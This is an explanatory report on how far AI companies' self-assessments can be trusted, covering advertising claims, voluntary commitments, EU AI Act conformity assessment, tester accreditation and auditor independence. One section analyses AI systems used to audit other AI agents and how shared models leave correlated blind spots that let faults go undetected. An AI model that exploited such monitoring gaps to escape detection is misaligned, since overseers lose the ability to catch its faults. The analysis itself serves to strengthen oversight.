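Advertising claims that customers can't easily check can be much further from the truth than scores on public tests. Workado, a US company, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, brought a complaint alleging that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and that the tool's model had learned to classify only academic writing. A final FTC order now bars Workado from advertising the tool's accuracy without reliable evidence. This single enforcement case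 doesn't show how common such claims are.

### Checks on voluntary commitments

Companies also certify themselves when they make promises and later say they have kept them. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's public documents for evidence up to the end of 2024.

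The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means there was too little public evidence, so a company with excellent security could still get one. Publishing security details might help thieves, and some of the companies mostly did not develop models. The study therefore measures how well outsiders can verify the promises, which they often can't do.

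A company's promise is easier to check when the promise is to publish something. Twenty companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of them had not done so by November 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, many drawn from older high-risk industries. The frameworks scored low, and their wording was often too vague to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. A vague promise is safer for the company because nobody can prove the company broke it, so the chance of exposure in the model stays low.

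More recent reports are unfavourable but less conclusive. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covers an outside review that found leading companies had quietly retreated from some safety protocols. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports an allegation rather than a legal finding: the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claims that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to.

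Companies can also fail to keep simple promises. Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had all promised to label AI-generated content. In 2025 the news outlet Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on these platforms over three weeks, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, or about a third. Indicator repeated the test in 2026 with a smaller set of more than 200 items and again found inconsistent labelling. The tests don't show whether the platforms missed content through lack of effort or because labelling is technically difficult.

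### What self-assessment does better

Companies are tempted to exaggerate mostly when they publish a result, so they have little temptation to do so with an internal test that only engineers see. Requiring them to publish every bad result could even do harm, because it would give them a reason not to look for problems.

Developers also have access to their models that outsiders must negotiate for. To measure the full abilities of leading US models, CAISI used versions unavailable to the public, with some safeguards switched off. The developers' staff can run such tests throughout development.

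Self-assessment is also faster. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release, which is quick for an outside review, but until then users had to rely largely on Z.ai's figures. If the screening vendor releases a new version every month, it can test every version itself, while a yearly audit covers one in twelve.

Cost matters most to small companies. In Gujarat, the fee that made honest audits possible was nearly twice the usual price, not including the cost of repeat measurements. BBBOnLine's experience suggests careful outside checks can also be hard to carry out on a large scale.

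Perhaps the best argument for testing before launch is that a vendor who finds an impact ratio of 0.70 can change the software before it rejects anyone. An audit based on live decisions can find the same problem only after applicants have lost out.

These advantages are reasons to keep self-assessment, but its results still need checks. The vendor could assess each release and publish the figures, and an independent tester could re-check one release in five, chosen at random as in Gujarat. If a re-check always exposed a false claim, a vendor would expect to lose by lying whenever the penalty was more than five times the gain.

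## Who may audit: legal routes, accreditation and levels of assurance

If a vendor tests its own software and accepts occasional re-checks, buyers need to know whether whoever does the re-checking is competent and free to report unfavourable results. European law requires an outside assessor for some AI systems, though not for hiring software. Elsewhere, governments and industry bodies are still working out who should qualify as an assessor and how much to rely on an assessment.

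### Which systems need an outside assessor in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company puts a high-risk system on the market, and Article 43 determines who carries it out. In the procedure called internal control, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) does the assessment itself. In the other main procedure, a notified body does the assessment. This is an outside organisation, usually private, that a national authority has designated for such work.

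| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition at a distance, if the provider fully applies the EU's official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider does not fully apply those standards or they do not exist | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Hiring, education, credit and other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
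| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

The vendor of the CV screener therefore assesses its own product. VDE points out that the European Commission can make outside assessment compulsory for more uses when providers don't apply official standards. VDE tests products itself, so it could gain from this.

Some hiring tools may avoid even self-assessment. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that a system on the list does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A vendor might succeed in claiming this exemption for software that only reformats CVs, but would struggle to claim it for software that ranks applicants. New York's law leaves a similar judgement to employers, but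 nobody there learns which employers have decided that the law does not apply to them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, EU providers that rely on the exemption must still register the system in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop this duty in 2026, but lawmakers kept it, so regulators will have a list of exempt systems to examine.

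The rule for regulated products has a different weakness. An AI component counts as high-risk under this rule only if the law on the product already requires an outside assessment. If toy-safety law let a manufacturer assess a doll itself, a chatbot inside the doll would not be high-risk under this rule, regardless of how it talked to children. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own names, conclude that the Act fails to consider AI-specific risks adequately because it relies on laws written for other hazards.

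### What the provider checks and signs

Internal control has three steps, set out in *Annex VI* of the Act. The vendor verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation to assess whether the screener complies. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the screener after release match the documentation. None of these steps involves an outsider or a fixed impact ratio.

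The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity and, under the European Commission's *Article 47*, must keep it available to national authorities for ten years. The EU AI Act requires the declaration to state that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility". This is self-certification, but unlike with a voluntary label, a false statement can lead to a fine.

The fine's deterrent effect depends on its size and the chance of an inspection. For most breaches of a provider's duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A small vendor with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks at most €300,000. If it has a 5% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most €15,000, far less than a false claim might bring in. Authorities can also take a product off the market, which would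 probably worry the vendor more.

### What a notified body can examine

A notified body has much stronger powers than New York's bias auditors. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and it can get full access to the training and test data when its task requires it. It can demand more evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it.

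The notified body can access the model's weights only after exhausting all other reasonable means and making a reasoned request. This could be an obstacle for a robustness assessment, since exact verification needs the weights from the start.

If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions. If it does not comply, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. The provider has to report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they need a new assessment. The notified body also carries out periodic audits and may visit the premises where the provider develops the system.

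The provider chooses the notified body and must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another. This makes it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor, but the provider can still pick one with a lenient reputation. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess.

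### What changed in 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply to hiring software from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force six days before that date and postponed them by 16 months. Its preamble cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment arrangements. Without the postponement, companies would have had to declare compliance before the standards explaining how to comply were finished.

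The delay also helps companies that launch early. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that releases its screener in November 2027 and makes only small changes might never have to assess it. If the system is for public authorities, such as Barcelona's employment agency, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

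Permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias previously covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. It now extends to their customers and to other AI systems, so a hospital could test how the screener treats its own applicants. The data must be necessary for this purpose, the company must delete them once it has corrected the bias, and no other party may have access to them. Read literally, the last condition could stop an independent auditor from repeating the hospital's test on the same records.

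The Act also requires a vendor that builds on another company's model to agree in writing with the supplier on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The 2026 amendments allow fines for companies that ignore this duty. These rules should help a vendor that can't find out when its supplier changes a licensed language model.

Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machines, and the Commission will instead add requirements to the separate machinery law.

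### Certifying the management, and certifying the certifier

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard used for Workday's certificate, covers how an organisation manages AI. A company seeking certification has to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The certifier checks that these processes exist and that staff follow them. The standard sets no minimum for fairness or accuracy, so one certified vendor could sell a screener with an impact ratio of 0.95 and another could sell one with a ratio of 0.60.

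The certificate still has some value, because a vendor that must assess its systems' effects on people is more likely to compute an impact ratio. But a buyer should treat the certificate as evidence about the vendor's habits and ask for the ratio separately. The certificate doesn't replace either of the AI Act's procedures.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, covers the organisations that issue these certificates. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers of management systems, and accreditation bodies can use it to decide whether to accredit a certifier. Certifiers such as Schellman were accredited before the standard was published.

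According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to be impartial, which concerns who controls and pays them. They argue that an audit can satisfy such rules and still be unreliable if the auditor uses the same AI model as the company or relies on records the company could have altered.

### Singapore and Britain: checking the testers

Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which opened on 14 October 2026, examines firms that test AI applications for others. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) names the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed that each firm is accredited only for specific kinds of testing and encouraged other experienced firms to apply.

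Under its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the AI Verify Foundation checks a firm's claimed testing services against guidance such as IMDA's Starter Kit and reviews its finances, track record and capacity. Firms must also commit to doing business in Singapore. The programme is for firms that test generative AI, so it would not help a hospital find someone to test a conventional CV screener.

Accreditation lasts 12 months, which is sensible because attack methods can become outdated within that time. The Foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee the safety of any system a firm tests. An assessment does not cover later updates or risks outside the agreed scope, and the buyer remains responsible for deciding whether to accept the risk.

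The Foundation charges no fees, so it has no direct financial reason to approve a weak firm. However, it wants to build a supply of testers, and it introduces accredited firms to potential customers. Publishing the number of rejected applicants would help outsiders judge how strict it is.

Britain has a larger market but no equivalent programme. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government counted more than 524 companies offering AI assurance, worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, but independent assessors made up only a small part of the market. The government planned to develop a profession first, beginning with a code of ethics and a skills framework. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the existing work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The risk-management toolkit that followed in September 2026 doesn't define independence, so it doesn't help a department choose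 a tester.

### American proposals and the White House accord

The United States has no general requirement for outside AI audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes several competing models:

- compulsory audits for particular uses, as in New York's hiring law;
- private verification organisations that certify models against specific claims or requirements;
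- a single testing body, wholly or partly independent;
- a government agency that approves systems before release;
- outside evaluators who work inside AI companies.

Proposals for outside oversight would give outsiders very different amounts of power. An agency that approves releases can stop a product, whereas a private verifier can only withhold a certificate, which matters little if customers don't ask for one. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires even less, because large developers must disclose how they use outside assessors but don't have to hire any.

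The most immediate deadline is 31 December 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by then, under voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check. An auditor can use the time to learn how a company works, but a company could also prefer a firm it expects to interpret the standards generously.

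Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, that the accord also does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then assess them, and two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different quality. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably win business if the government required accreditation. The criticism is still sound, because the same omission caused trouble in older kinds of auditing, but accreditation is only one possible remedy.

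The CDT article warns that a badly designed assessment system can overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. An audit of the CV screener would overlook an important cause of risk if it tested the software but not the keywords recruiters type in. It would neglect a serious harm if it covered cyberattacks but not rejected applicants, and it would protect the vendor more than the public if the vendor could use a narrow report as a defence against a discrimination claim.

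### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of certainty. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most advanced models.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely the company's own information, mostly about one system | The best current practice; recommended as a starting point |
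| AAL-2 | More confidential information and fewer company statements, with a view of the whole company | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across more systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An assurance level describes how sure the auditor is, not how well the company did, so a company could receive a very critical report at AAL-4 or a very favourable one at AAL-1. Readers could easily miss this, since people in the MyJob experiments treated the mere presence of a label as good news. Auditors who report a level should therefore also state plainly whether they had to take the company's word for anything important.

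If AAL-1 in the table is the best current practice, no outside auditor can yet rule out that a leading developer has deceived it. Brundage and colleagues want governments, companies and charities to fund research and trials that would make the higher levels possible.

The proposal covers misuse, harmful errors, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. It has no separate category for unequal treatment of job applicants, so a hospital could not judge from even a high assurance level whether a product is fair. Many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

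### When the auditor runs on the same model

Many auditors now use AI to check AI, and Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol addresses the risk that the two systems make the same mistakes. It gives separate grades from 0 to 3 for control of the auditor, shared technology and evidence, and the lowest is the overall grade.

An audit scores 0 for control if the company reviews itself, 1 if a second team under the same management does the review, and 2 if the company pays a separate firm to do it. Most outside audits of algorithms today score 2. A score of 3 requires someone other than the company to appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor must have an enforceable right of access.

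Shared technology includes the underlying model, its safety training, its filters, and the tools and computers it uses. Let *p* be the chance that either the audited system or its AI auditor misses a given fault, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 4% of faults. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%. With a correlation of 1, both miss the same 20%, so the auditor adds nothing.

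Adding more auditors of the same kind helps surprisingly little. The number of independent opinions that *n* equally correlated auditors provide is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two.

Ghanem and Al-Bander explain this with a model from reliability engineering. Suppose 15% of faults lie in a blind spot shared by every system built on one model, and each system independently misses 10% of the rest. Each system then misses 23.5% of all faults. At least 15% of faults will go undetected however many auditors built on the same model are added. Adding one auditor built on an unrelated model, even if it also misses 23.5% of faults, would reduce the share that goes undetected to about 5.5%.

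Using another company's model may not make an audit independent. The paper cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided the equivalent of only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. People working separately can also make the same mistakes. In an earlier experiment, 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. A human reviewer shares none of an AI system's components, but may still find the same cases difficult.

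Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a company's audit team using a second AI agent and the provider's logs would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. They did not measure this figure, and it depends heavily on their assumptions that 90% of an agent's misses come from causes it shares with the audited system and that an internal team reports a fault 60% of the time. But they found that such an audit catches nothing in half of their categories of fault, whatever the two assumed percentages.

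The protocol is for agents that act with little supervision. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider an ordinary model audit sufficient for a classifier that scores applications and leaves the decision to a human. Suppose the vendor replaced its screener with an agent that rejects applicants on its own, and the auditor used the same language model to grade the agent's decisions. The audit would probably get a 0, even if the firm were independent and kept good records. The firm could fix this by having people redo the most important checks.

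### The cost of outside assessment

An assessment costs about the same whether a product has ten customers or a thousand, so a €50,000 assessment comes to €5,000 per customer for the small vendor and €50 for the large one. Compulsory audits could therefore drive small firms out of the market, a danger Desai also acknowledges.

Regulators can require less where less is at stake, as the EU AI Act does by exempting most AI systems from conformity assessment. The Act also lets small and medium-sized firms file simplified technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger firms. Standard materials could also save time. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) provides interview questions, a chart of who is responsible at each stage, a scale for rating both the process and its results, and a report template, though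 these have had only early testing.

Low fees can make audits worse. Auditors in Gujarat, for example, charged too little to do the work properly. A regulator that wants to reduce the burden of auditing should assess fewer products thoroughly rather than all of them superficially.

### Finding enough qualified people

Few people understand both AI and auditing, and the best qualified can often earn more by building models. If governments require audits before there are enough auditors, companies will get either long delays or superficial reports. The EU's postponement partly reflects this problem.

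The 2026 amendments try to expand assessment capacity by letting organisations that already assess products such as medical devices reuse their documents and, where the product law allows it, make a single application to assess AI too. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply. This is faster than applying from scratch, but expertise in medical devices doesn't guarantee expertise in machine learning. The amendments partly address this by listing AI technologies separately, such as systems that process text or images, so that each approval specifies which ones the organisation can assess.

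interface, a European think tank, proposes that governments use grants and competitions to build up the market and also expand their own testing institutes. Brundage and colleagues suggest that specialist firms form consortia, so that no single auditor has to be expert in both cybersecurity and corporate governance. Both ideas seem more realistic than waiting for a complete profession to appear, and public institutes could also train people who later work for private auditors.

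### Who should pay the auditor

The most serious objection is that auditors may come to serve the industry they check. Leading AI companies have called for outside evaluators to work inside them, like the inspectors stationed at nuclear power plants. In response, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets conditions for such work. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should not accept payment that depends on their findings, and should be open about their methods, findings and access.

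Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replies that the Forum's members are too close to the industry. Many of its 12 member organisations, with a few exceptions such as CDT, share donors concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and people move between these organisations, their funders and AI companies. A second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), criticises the Forum's detailed independence standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman argues that its employment check misses pending job offers and recent jobs at the company being evaluated, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot stop evaluators from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

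Neither article shows that a particular evaluation was wrong, and careers will inevitably overlap in a field this small. But the point about future invitations is hard to answer, because the incentive applies even to an evaluator who takes no money from the company, and better disclosure would not remove it.

Several reforms would go further. Brundage and colleagues call for waiting periods when people move between companies and auditors, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, arguing that safety claims currently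 rest entirely on tests by the developer or by firms the developer selects. That is the usual arrangement, but the claim is slightly overstated, since CAISI chose its own tests for DeepSeek and Z.ai.

The EU has adopted half of such a reform for a small group of systems. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment, the Commission appoints the notified body. This should at least stop the company from choosing the assessor it expects to be most lenient. The company still pays that body directly, though, whereas a central fund paid the auditors in the Gujarat experiment.

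A fuller version would collect a fixed fee from every company that needs an audit, assign auditors at random and pay them from the pooled fees. Auditors would earn the same amount whatever they found. They would also need a legal right to return, because otherwise a company could punish a bad report by refusing the next visit.
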